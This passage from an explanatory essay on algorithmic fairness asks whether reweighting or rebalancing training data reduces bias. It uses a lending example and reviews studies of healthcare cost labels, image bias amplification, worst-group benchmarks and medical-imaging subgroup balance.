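A supporter can reply that this calculation assumes the labels are correct. If staff recorded good borrowers from B as defaulters, some of the extra loans would go to people who will repay. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) describes a proof by Blum and Stangl for data that underrepresent a disadvantaged group and mislabel some of its good cases. They show that a learner that must satisfy a well-chosen fairness constraint can recover from even extreme bias of this kind, so the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy disappears. However, the proof relies on a simplified setting and does not help a lender whose labels are accurate. Later extensions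 require that the best model already be fair.

So the reason for the gap matters. Correction makes most sense for a label such as "hired", which records a judgement that may have been prejudiced. It makes much less sense for a label such as "defaulted", if the label is accurate, because reweighting the data does not raise anyone's income. A lender that wants to make up for past injustice could openly offer people from B smaller loans or lower interest rates, without training a model on data that misdescribes them.

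A lender can also correct only part of the gap. Kamiran and Calders accept that removing all of it is often too strict. In their example, a car insurer that turns away drivers with several past accidents will refuse more men than women, which they find acceptable because the accidents explain the difference. The lender could similarly calculate weights within each income band, to remove only the part of the gap that income doesn't explain. The lender would need more data, because the 20 good borrowers from B would be spread over several bands, and would have to decide whether income is itself a result of past unfairness.

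### Legal limits

Discrimination law sometimes supports ignoring a real difference between groups. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with repayments and uses ethnicity as a stand-in. This might make the bank's predictions more accurate, but it would be illegal in the United States. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that from December 2012 insurers could no longer charge women less than men, despite clear evidence that male drivers had more accidents.

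Correction can also create legal problems, because reweighing and relabelling treat past borrowers differently by group. Kamiran and Calders worry that a company could be liable for "reverse discrimination" if its model used an applicant's group to offset an earlier bias. Their preferred approach therefore uses group only to prepare the training data. The final model doesn't take group as an input, so two applicants with identical features get the same score.

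This protects the lender from the charge that it applies different rules to different applicants, but perhaps not from a challenge to its use of group membership in choosing the weights. The statutes that Kamiran and Calders cite, such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, are older than reweighing. A court might accept the weights as a remedy for an earlier bias or object to them as an advantage based on ethnicity. A lender with independent evidence of that bias would presumably have a stronger case than one that had assumed it.

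## The case for changing something other than the mix of data

Changing the mix of data changes how much each record counts but leaves its contents the same, including any errors in its label. Some researchers therefore favor other remedies. They argue that unfairness often comes from what the label measures, which features the data include, what the model can express, or how people use its scores, and that changing the mix corrects none of these.

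Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that differences in skin have led to systematic racial bias in their readings. A hospital that adds more records from the affected patients to its training data also adds more biased readings.

The model can also be too simple. In the earlier example, 60% of A and 40% of B repaid at the same income, so a model that ignored group was wrong about both groups under every mix of the two. It could be right about both if it took group as an input.

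Using scores can also cause harm. Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, points out that people with low incomes have more trouble getting loans, pay higher interest, and develop worse credit. A lender that uses scores to charge B more may cause some of the defaults it later trains on.

### A health-care program that predicted cost

The best-known case concerns a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such programs to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the program's risk scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the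 extra care automatically.

At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. The program did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. A program that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how much care Black patients need.

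More records from Black patients would only help the program predict their costs more accurately. Reweighing might even make things worse. Black patients in the study were sicker and cost more on average ($8,442 a year, compared with $7,540 for white patients), so making cost independent of race would probably mean giving less weight to Black patients with high costs.

The researchers then trained three models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

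| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group with the highest scores. That group also accounted for more of the illness, though less of the cost, than the group selected by predicted cost.

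The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, and kept the features and the training method the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, because nothing else changed. The new label may still be imperfect, since people who see doctors less often probably receive fewer diagnoses. But Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function at a given score, so the way doctors record diagnoses does not explain the original gap.

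Ordinary checks can miss a fault like this. Autor explains that a label can be correct on average across all patients but too low for Black patients and too high for white ones.

### Pictures balanced label by label

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether balancing stops image models from exaggerating gender associations. They used two collections of pictures of people: COCO, where the task is to recognise objects, and imSitu, where the task is to recognise actions. Their method had four steps:

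1. They trained a model to recognise the objects or actions.
2. They trained a second model to guess from the first model's output whether the picture showed a man or a woman. They used equal numbers of each, so pure guessing would be right 50% of the time.
3. They repeated step 2 with the correct labels in place of the model's output, after adding random errors until the labels were as inaccurate as the first model.
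4. They subtracted the accuracy in step 3 from the accuracy in step 2. A positive difference, which they call bias amplification, means that the model's output reveals more about gender than its task and its error rate can explain.

They then dropped pictures until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women, and ran the test again.

| Collection | Training data | Gender guessed correctly from model output | Gender guessed correctly from labels with errors | Amplification (points) |
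|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Original | 70.5% | 60.5% | 10 |
| COCO | Balanced | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10 |
| imSitu | Original | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20 |
| imSitu | Balanced | 74.8% | 53.2% | 22 |

Balancing made the labels almost useless for guessing gender, but amplification did not fall. Wang and colleagues think unlabelled features are the cause. For example, the pictures may show equal numbers of men and women cooking, but if children often appear in those scenes, the model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children also appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will then predict cooking too often for women. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object, so a developer cannot balance everything that might act as a clue.

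The result is a little better than the last column alone would indicate, because balancing COCO made gender harder to guess from the model's output by 7 percentage points. Some of the measured amplification may also come from the method, since the second model was given detailed scores in step 2 but only yes-or-no labels in step 3, and scores carry more information. But that would affect the original and balanced data alike, so it doesn't explain why balancing failed to reduce amplification.

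Balancing also cut the COCO training set from 22,826 pictures to 6,156, and the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false detections, fell from 54 to 43.

Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training. A second network is trained to predict gender from the model's internal representation of a picture, while the model is trained to recognise objects and to make those predictions fail. With the original data, this reduced amplification from 10 to 5 points on COCO and from 20 to 7 on imSitu, while the F1 score fell by only about 1 point on COCO and 2 on imSitu.

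### Why balancing can fail even with the right proportions

Schrouff and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to work out when balancing will fail. They study balancing that makes the label and group independent, as reweighing does. In one diagram where this fails, the label and the group both affect the same feature.

In the lender's terms, their numerical example has 250 records in each combination of group and label, so half of each group repays. The only feature is whether someone has a clean credit record. Good borrowers always have one. Bad borrowers from A also have one, because the credit bureau misses their late payments, but bad borrowers from B don't.

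1. A clean record belongs to all 500 people from A and to the 250 good borrowers from B, or 750 people in total.
2. Of those 750 people, 500 repay, so the best prediction for someone with a clean record is two thirds. Nobody without a clean record repays, so the best prediction for them is zero.
3. Everyone in A gets a prediction of two thirds. In B, half get two thirds and half get zero, for an average of one third.

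The model therefore rates A twice as highly as B, although the two groups repay equally often in the balanced data. Balancing removed the association between group and repayment but did not change the bureau's different treatment of the groups. If the model took group as an input, its average prediction would be 50% for both, but the lender would still need another feature to tell good borrowers from bad ones in A.

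Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing does not, in general, delete an arrow from the diagram, so balanced data may not look as they would if nothing had ever linked group to repayment. Suppose that groups A and B each have 200 people, half of them with high incomes. Income and family wealth both affect repayment, but family wealth is greater in A and is not recorded in the file.

| Group | High income, repaid | Low income, repaid | High income, defaulted | Low income, defaulted |
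|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 50 | 90 |

To balance the data, the lender weights the records so that each group has 100 good borrowers and 100 bad ones. This gives more weight to B's 60 good borrowers, 50 of whom have high incomes, and to A's 60 bad borrowers, 50 of whom have low incomes. After weighting, people with high incomes make up about 60% of B and 40% of A. If the lender could have removed the effect of family wealth itself, people with high incomes would still make up half of each group. Balancing has therefore removed the association between group and repayment but created one between group and income.

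The new association can interfere with other remedies. In the original data, income is unrelated to group, so a model can use it freely and still give both groups the same average prediction. If the lender trains on the balanced data and requires equal average predictions, the model has to discard some of the information income provides about repayment. In Schrouff and colleagues' experiments with product reviews, a constraint of this kind made accuracy steadier across different test sets when they trained on the original data, but at moderate strengths it made accuracy less steady when they trained on balanced data.

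They also give two conditions that guarantee balancing will work if only the association between group and label changes between training and use. First, among people with the same label, the features the model ought to use must be unrelated to group. Second, among people in the same group, the other features must be unrelated both to the label and to the features the model ought to use. Their pictures of digits with coloured noise met these conditions, and balancing worked well. Predictions about people will often violate the first condition, because features such as income are causes of the outcome. Balancing may still help in such cases, but without a guarantee.

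A developer needs to know the diagram to check the conditions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that algorithms that infer diagrams from data need help from experts, who may disagree.

### What the alternatives need

| Change | When it can help | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A better label | The label is a poor stand-in for the real outcome | A truer record of the outcome, at least for some people |
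| Different features | Good and bad cases look alike in one group, or a feature mostly reflects how people recorded the label | New measurements, or good reason to drop a feature |
| A fairness constraint in training | The model relies on clues linked to group | Control of the training process, group labels for the training data, and a choice of fairness measure |
| Group thresholds | Scores rank people well within each group | Each applicant's group at the time of the decision, and legal permission to use it |
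| Not deploying the system | No available label or feature is good enough | Another way to make the decision |

A better label may be too expensive to collect for everyone. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, suggest collecting it for a small sample instead. Even if the sample is too small to train a model, a developer can use it to test which features improve predictions of the real outcome. The lender could, for instance, have someone recheck the payment histories of a few hundred borrowers.

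Using **different features** sometimes means using fewer. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information can make a model worse when the label is biased, although developers often assume it can't. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will therefore rank the two people in the wrong order for their risk of committing a crime. The general rule is to drop a feature if, given the other features, it is associated with the recorded label in one direction and with the real outcome in the other.

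They tested this on a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data with two models that predicted cost. One used all 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographics. At every program size, the model with fewer features selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. So a hospital that has only the cost label can still reduce the harm. Some other features are suspect for the same reason. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury, which mainly show that a patient uses a lot of health care.

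**A fairness constraint** changes what the algorithm minimises. Instead of prediction error alone, it minimises

prediction error + λ × (a measure of unfairness)

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for fairness. The choice of measure matters, because a model can satisfy it in unhelpful ways. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to detect blond hair in a collection of celebrity photos where about half of the women but only 7% of the men were blond. A constraint reduced the gap in error rates between the sexes from 24 percentage points to almost zero, but worst-group accuracy fell from 31% to 15%. The model had probably learned to answer "not blond" nearly every time. Balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy to 67%.

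A constraint can also hide the reason for a gap. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) warns that a model can satisfy demographic parity while the discrimination behind the data continues. It describes a way to split a gap into a direct effect of group, an effect that passes through other factors, and an association due to shared background. For the lender, these might come from staff who record B's late payments more strictly, lower pay in B, and a regional recession where more of B lives. Better labels would address only the first. The split requires a causal diagram, though, and sometimes can't be calculated from observed data.

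**Group thresholds** change the score each group needs for approval without changing the model. They are easy to adjust, and they work even with a model the lender bought from someone else. But they can't distinguish between members of a group who have the same score. In the clean-record example, everyone in A has the same score, so any threshold approves all of them or none. Thresholds also treat two applicants with identical scores differently because of their group. Kamiran and Calders worried that this kind of open use of group could bring a claim of reverse discrimination.

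**Not deploying the system** is the safest choice only if decisions would be better without it. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, doctors had the final say on whether to enrol patients whom the program scored above the 55th percentile. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2%. This suggests that human judgement would not automatically have fixed the problem, although the study did not test doctors working alone, because the program's scores influenced their choices.

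### The reply from people who balance

Changing the mix of data is simple and works with any model. Developers can weight or resample records without redesigning the training process, whereas adversarial training requires a second network and careful tuning. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that balancing has sometimes performed as well as more complex methods. Balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy even in the blond-hair test, which they count as a partial failure.

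Some gaps do come from having too few records. The lender has 20 good borrowers from B, and correcting their labels or adding a feature would not give it more. Several of the alternatives increase the need for data. A model that takes group as an input has to learn about B mostly from B's records, and each extra feature divides those records further. In such cases, collecting records from more people in B is a better first step than changing the algorithm. This may be why so many of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees looked to data collection first. But this argument supports only collecting new records, not repeating or reweighting the old ones.

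A developer can also combine the approaches. Wang and colleagues got their lowest amplification, 2.5 points on COCO and 4.6 on imSitu, by using adversarial training on balanced data, but accuracy also fell further. The lender's example of income and family wealth is a reason to test such combinations before relying on them.

The two sides overlap, because some changes to data leave group shares alone. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their remedy as a change to the data, since they replaced the label and kept the algorithm. *CausalPre* (2025) goes further and edits a whole dataset to remove unfair causal relationships, without requiring a full causal diagram. It faces a familiar trade-off, since heavier editing removes more of the unfairness but makes the data less useful.

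## Does a group gain when its share of the training data rises?

A group that is almost absent from the training data often gains when developers add more of its records. Beyond that point, balancing the data led to large gains in some experiments, had no effect in others, and left the group worse off in a few. These results differ partly because researchers use the word "balancing" for several different changes to the data.

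### Benchmarks with misleading clues

Much of the support for balancing comes from four standard datasets. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, used them to compare simple balancing with more complex methods. Each dataset contains a clue that usually goes with the right answer but sometimes misleads:

- CelebA consists of celebrity photos. The task is to spot blond hair, and the clue is sex, because 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men.
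- Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the clue is the background.
- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and the clue is a word such as "never", which is more common in contradictions.
- CivilComments consists of online comments. The task is to spot toxic ones, and the clue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

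In these tests, a "group" is one combination of clue and label, such as blond men. It corresponds to a cell in the lender's example, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any cell.

| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Draw each label equally often | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
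| Drop records until labels are equal | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Draw each cell equally often | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Drop records until cells are equal | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Dropping records until the cells were equal raised the average across the four datasets from 73.5% to 78.8%, close to the 80.5% reached by the most complex method in the table. It did so with very little data, since CelebA contains only 1,387 blond men and making the cells equal left about 5,500 of its 162,770 photos. In Waterbirds, it left 224 of 4,795 images.

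However, this is weak evidence that a larger share helps a group. Men already made up 42% of the celebrity photos, and balancing the cells raised that only to 50%. The proportion of blonds among the men rose much more, from 2% to 50%. A model trained on the original photos could do well by treating "man" as a sign of "not blond", and balancing made that clue useless.

Balancing helped little on MultiNLI, where the misleading words appear in only 7% of the pairs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the words affected too few pairs to justify discarding so much data.

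All of these figures also depend on a validation set with cell labels, which the researchers used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When they chose by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst cell fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. The loss was larger than the gain from balancing, so a team that doesn't know people's groups is unlikely to get results like these.

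### Different ways to balance the same data

Drawing a record more often and giving it more weight should have the same effect on average. In practice, the choice can matter a great deal, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They balanced the labels in the same four datasets by dropping records, by drawing the rarer label more often, or by giving more weight to the model's error on it. On CelebA, weighting the error gave very poor accuracy on the worst cell. Dropping records gave the best accuracy there, but it can do substantial damage on Waterbirds. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because dropping records with the more common label can discard most of a rare cell within it.

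The damage seems to come from how neural networks train, not from the mix itself. A network turns each record into a list of numbers, and its last layer makes the decision from those numbers. Hill and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a badly trained network, using balanced records they had held back. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst cell returned to about the level of the best method.

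The length of training matters too. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that models trained by drawing rare records more often did best early on and then sometimes got worse, while models trained on the reduced data stayed stable. The two teams also disagree about CivilComments. In the table above, drawing each label equally often beats dropping records by 16 points, but Hill and colleagues report that drawing or weighting the rarer label more heavily can do substantial harm on that dataset. When a team's attempt at balancing fails, the mix may therefore have been reasonable and the training method poor.

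Hill and colleagues also varied the size of the small cells from a twentieth of the large ones to the same size, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining the last layer brought significant gains only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. MultiNLI was again an exception, with accuracy on its worst cell falling as the cells approached equal size, because its best mix gives the larger cells more records.

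### How many records equal error requires

Borza and colleagues asked whether more representative data lead to fairer models. They measured representativeness as the distance between a dataset's group shares and a target, and this measure can cover several attributes at once. If the target is 30% men and 70% young people, a dataset with 25% men and 60% young people is at a distance of 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

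They began with a model that has a single feature, such as a credit score. Suppose a person repays if their score plus some random noise exceeds a threshold. The noise has a standard deviation of σ_A in group A and σ_B in group B, and the lender has n_A and n_B records. The expected difference between the groups' error rates is then

error on B − error on A = √(2/π) × (σ_B / √n_B − σ_A / √n_A)

This is zero when σ_B / √n_B equals σ_A / √n_A. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

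n_B / n_A = σ_B² / σ_A²

For equal error, the lender needs four times as many records from B as from A if the outcomes in B are twice as noisy, or 800 from B and 200 from A. If the outcomes are equally noisy, it needs 500 from each group. Moving from the shares in the lender's file to population shares would then remove about 70% of the gap, and moving on to equal groups would remove the rest. Population shares would give equal error only if the noise in B were about two thirds of the noise in A.

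A lender rarely knows how noisy each group's outcomes are. The formula also leaves out error that no amount of data can remove, so the gap shrinks to zero as both groups' records increase. But if B's repayments depended heavily on chance, they would be harder to predict than the other group's even with a million records from each.

Borza and colleagues then used six datasets, on bar exams, loan repayment, recovery in intensive care, public salaries in Texas, income, and crime. Four recorded locations, so the researchers could test methods for choosing where to collect data. Their own method estimated the mix of groups at each site and picked the site most likely to bring the dataset closer to the target. It generally got closer than the alternatives, but the target was an even split on every attribute, so "representative" in this test meant balanced between groups. A lender with the same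 target would aim to get 50% of its data from B, although B makes up 30% of its applicants.

The researchers varied a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100%. In the intensive-care data, with random samples of 2,000 patients, a larger share either improved the model's ranking of that group's patients, often only slightly, or didn't harm it. At some mix, the model performed equally well on the age groups, but for ethnicity and sex it performed better on one group at every mix. In the UCI Adult income data, the mix had little effect except when a group's share was near 0% or 100%.

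Changing the model did more for UCI Adult. The researchers trained sets of decision trees of increasing size and depth. Whatever the mix, larger models narrowed the gap between the sexes in the proportion of high earners identified. Overall accuracy also tended to rise, but only the largest models ranked people somewhat less well. A group whose outcomes follow a complicated pattern can therefore gain from a model that can learn the pattern, without any new records. The lender should be more careful about using a large model, because it could memorise the 100 people from B.

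### Groups that the model already treats alike

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to explain why a group's share of the training data affects results for some groups and not others. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then continued its training on 11 equal-sized datasets in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They did this for many ways of dividing chest X-rays, photos of skin lesions and online comments into groups, and repeated each experiment nine times.

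For each division, a straight line fitted to the model's accuracy on a group against that group's share of the training data had a slope between 0 and 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means accuracy is 14 percentage points higher when all the records come from the group than when none do. On chest X-rays, the model did equally well on older patients whether or not the later training included any. On skin lesions, it was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the later training had left them out.

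Even with a slope of 0.14, raising B's share from 10% to 30% would raise accuracy on B by only 2.8 points. If the lender tested its model on 100 people from B and was right about 80 of them, the standard error would be 4 points, so the lender could easily miss the improvement. Some null results in this field may also come from test sets too small to detect an improvement.

Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations for the differences in slope. A group might gain more if it was rare in the earlier training data, if the earlier model did badly on it, or if its labels were unbalanced. None of these consistently predicted the effect. X-rays of patients with medical support devices, for example, made up less than 20% of the earlier data, but adding more of them later brought no improvement.

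The researchers propose that the effect depends on the numbers that the earlier model computes for each record before its last layer. If these numbers are similar in both groups among people with the same label, the last layer can learn the same rule from either group's records. Otherwise, it needs records from both. They illustrate this with a model that tells odd digits from even ones. The trained model computes similar numbers for red and green digits, and changing the share of each colour made almost no difference. Low and high digits have different shapes, and accuracy on either kind dropped sharply when the later training included few digits of that kind.

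A theorem makes part of this idea precise. It uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two groups' probabilities of falling in any one region. The distance is 0 for groups with identical distributions and 1 for groups that never overlap. Suppose it is at most ε among people with the same label, and two models differ only in their last layer. Then for each group

change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

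The argument has three steps:

1. For each label, the group's distribution is within ε of the distribution for everyone with that label.
2. Any last layer's accuracy on the group is therefore within ε of its accuracy on everyone.
3. This is true of both models, so the change in the group's accuracy can exceed the overall change by at most 2ε.

If ε is 0.02 and a new mix changes the lender's overall accuracy by one point, accuracy on B can change by at most five points.

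The argument holds for balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive and negative records, which Alloula and colleagues used in their main experiments. It can fail for ordinary accuracy when base rates differ. Suppose the lender's features carry no information, so ε is 0, and the lender switches from approving everyone to refusing everyone. Its overall accuracy in the population of use rises from 41% to 59%, but its accuracy on B rises from 20% to 80%.

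The theorem also guarantees only that the effect is small when the distance is small, so a large distance doesn't imply a large effect. Estimates of the distance tend to be too high for small groups, which is a problem for the skin images, where the smallest group had only 60.

In experiments that went beyond the theorem, groups that were further apart did respond more to their share of the training data. This remained true when the researchers trained whole models from scratch, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93. In another test, penalising the distance between groups during the first stage of training reduced that distance by about 13% and lowered the slope from 0.01 to 0.00. This fits the proposal, although the slope was already tiny.

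Image features, such as the angle of an X-ray, usually separated groups more than sex, age or ethnicity did. When the researchers adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by angle or procedure raised average accuracy on the groups by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race did little.

These results apply best to teams that adapt an existing model. In most of the experiments, the model had already learned from every group before the researchers removed one, so a group with a 0% share was not truly absent. When the researchers trained a model from scratch or retrained the whole network, some effects were up to ten times as large. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse their findings to avoid collecting data on marginalised groups. They also warn that a result for white and non-white patients may not hold for narrower ethnic groups.

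### Records from other hospitals

A team that needs more records from a small group often has to get them from another source. Tan, Shen and Chen (*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, 2026) studied the effects of doing this with intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 of its patients and tested them on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients to the training data, either from another hospital or from the same one, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group.

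No group showed a statistically significant link between the change in its share and the change in its accuracy. Neither the number of patients added from the group nor the similarity between the two hospitals' patients predicted the change in accuracy. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy for Black and white patients but reduced it for patients in the category "Other".

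However, some of the test groups were very small. At one hospital, 42 of 2,529 patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients. One changed prediction would move the group's accuracy by 14 points, so an effect of a few points could go unnoticed.

A better predictor was the difference between how often the model predicted the outcome for a group and how often the outcome occurred in that group. This difference limits accuracy. If the lender's model approves 47% of B when only 20% repay, it must be wrong about at least 27% of B, so its accuracy on B can't exceed 73%. Among minority patients, accuracy tended to rise when the added data reduced the difference. The base rates at the new hospital can therefore matter more than how many patients from the group it supplies. But to choose a hospital this way, a team must already know each group's true rate among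 its own patients.

Tan and colleagues also tried recalibration, which adjusts a model's scores after training to match observed outcomes. They used the outcomes of 200 patients they had held back. They conclude that combining recalibration with added data generally works best. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added data.

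| Added data | Recalibrated | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | No | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Best choice | Yes | +3.4 | +2.8 | +8.7 |
| Median choice | No | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Median choice | Yes | +1.5 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Worst choice | No | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst choice | Yes | −5.9 | +1.2 | −13.0 |

The conclusion holds for white patients, who did better with recalibration in every case. For Black patients, the best result came without recalibration. After a bad choice of data, recalibration made results worse for both Black patients and those in the "Other" category. This may be because the 200 patients came from the same mix as the training data and were mostly white at most hospitals, so recalibration mainly suited white patients.

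Borza and colleagues had a similar problem when they built their intensive-care datasets one hospital at a time. Raising a group's share above its share of the test data made the model worse for every group, whether the groups were defined by ethnicity or by sex. This did not happen when they drew patients from all the hospitals at once. Presumably, going hospital by hospital, they had to rely on the few hospitals where the group was common, which changed the mix of hospitals along with the mix of patients. A lender would take the same risk if a company in another region sold it records of people from B.

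### Chest X-rays of men and women

Some gaps persist whatever the training data contain. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect diseases in two public collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert. Women made up 0%, 50% or 100% of the training data, and the test data always had equal numbers of men and women. They used one image per patient, because a few patients had more than 80 and would have dominated the training. They repeated each experiment on ten different splits of the data.

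The share of women in the training data affected the results for some diseases, sometimes strongly. Weng and colleagues note that Larrazabal and colleagues also found a strong link in 2020. But in many cases models did better on the same sex whatever the share. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, models did better on men in the NIH images even when trained only on images of women. In the CheXpert images, the pattern was reversed.

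Earlier researchers had suspected that breast tissue caused the gap by obscuring the lungs. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of each image to remove the breasts, but the gap remained. A biological cause should also have produced the same pattern in both collections, but pneumothorax models showed large gaps only when tested on NIH images, whichever collection they were trained on. The gap seems to come largely from the NIH test images or their labels, which changing the mix of training data can't correct.

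The labels are one possible cause. Software extracted them from written reports and may have recorded "no change from previous" as "no finding" even when the patient was ill. Another possible cause is the chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. In both collections, the models in *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) were more likely to miss a collapsed lung if the patient had no drain. If drains are more common in one sex's images, the models could appear to do better on that sex without being any better at recognising the disease.

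Studies of other kinds of images have found similar results. Kate Čevora and two colleagues assembled CT scans of 1,582 people for *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* (2024), which tests software that outlines abdominal organs. Alloula and colleagues cite this paper and Weng and colleagues' work for cases in which results on images of women stayed the same or got worse as women's share of the training data rose. They also cite a 2025 paper by Claucich and colleagues, who found that equal shares are not always the fairest and attribute this to tasks being harder in some groups than in others. That agrees with Borza and colleagues' formula, in which the noisier group needs more records.

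### Gains for one group and losses for others

If the total number of records is fixed, a team that includes more people from one group must leave out people from another. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, compared different mixes of groups in the training data for models that infer depression from people's tweets. Their larger dataset included 1,400 people who had written that they had a diagnosis of depression and 1,400 who had not. White people and women were overrepresented. The researchers used software to estimate everyone's sex and ethnicity, and kept only the people whose estimates had high confidence.

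They trained models on all the data, on data that matched estimates of the real population with depression, and on equal numbers from each group. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Group | All data | Population shares | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 84 | 75 | 69 |
| Women of colour | 91 | 87 | 82 |
| White men | 83 | 74 | 68 |
| Men of colour | 45 | 56 | 48 |

The models did worst for men of colour, whose scores rose 11 points when the training data matched each group's share of the population, but only 3 points when the groups were equal in size. The gap between the best and worst scores was 46 points with all the data, 31 with population shares and 34 with equal groups. Equal groups narrowed the gap mainly by lowering everyone else's scores by 9 to 15 points. However, equal groups did best on the researchers' measures of differences in error rates, so which dataset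 looks fairer depends on the measure. The lower scores may also reflect smaller datasets, because matching the shares presumably meant leaving people out.

Men of colour may have gained so little because some features were uninformative for them, which more records cannot fix. People with depression generally used words such as "I" and "we" more often than others did, but the researchers found no such difference among men of colour. In a smaller dataset, models still did worse on people of colour when every group had the same number of records. They kept improving on people of colour as the researchers added records from other groups, so a group can gain without any increase in its own share.

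*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined who gains and loses under eight methods for reducing unfairness. The study ran 32 tasks, each repeated 20 times, using data about income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and health care. Two of the methods, reweighing and FairSMOTE, alter the balance of the training data. FairSMOTE balances the cells and also removes labels it identifies as biased. The table shows the true positive rate, which for a lender is the proportion of good borrowers it approves.

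| Method | Favoured group: average before and after | Tasks with a significant rise / fall | Disadvantaged group: average before and after | Tasks with a significant rise / fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 70.4% → 64.6% | 0 / 20 | 60.5% → 66.1% | 18 / 0 |
| FairSMOTE | 70.4% → 66.9% | 9 / 21 | 60.5% → 68.7% | 21 / 0 |

The disadvantaged group clearly gained, and the favoured group usually lost. In earlier studies of image and language models, by contrast, some methods narrowed gaps without helping the worst-off group at all. But reweighing also made one measure worse for the disadvantaged group, raising its false positive rate from 22.9% to 26.7%. For the lender, this would mean more loans to people from B who default. Because reweighing leaves group shares unchanged, its results show the effect of changing the base rates in the training data, not of giving a group a larger share.

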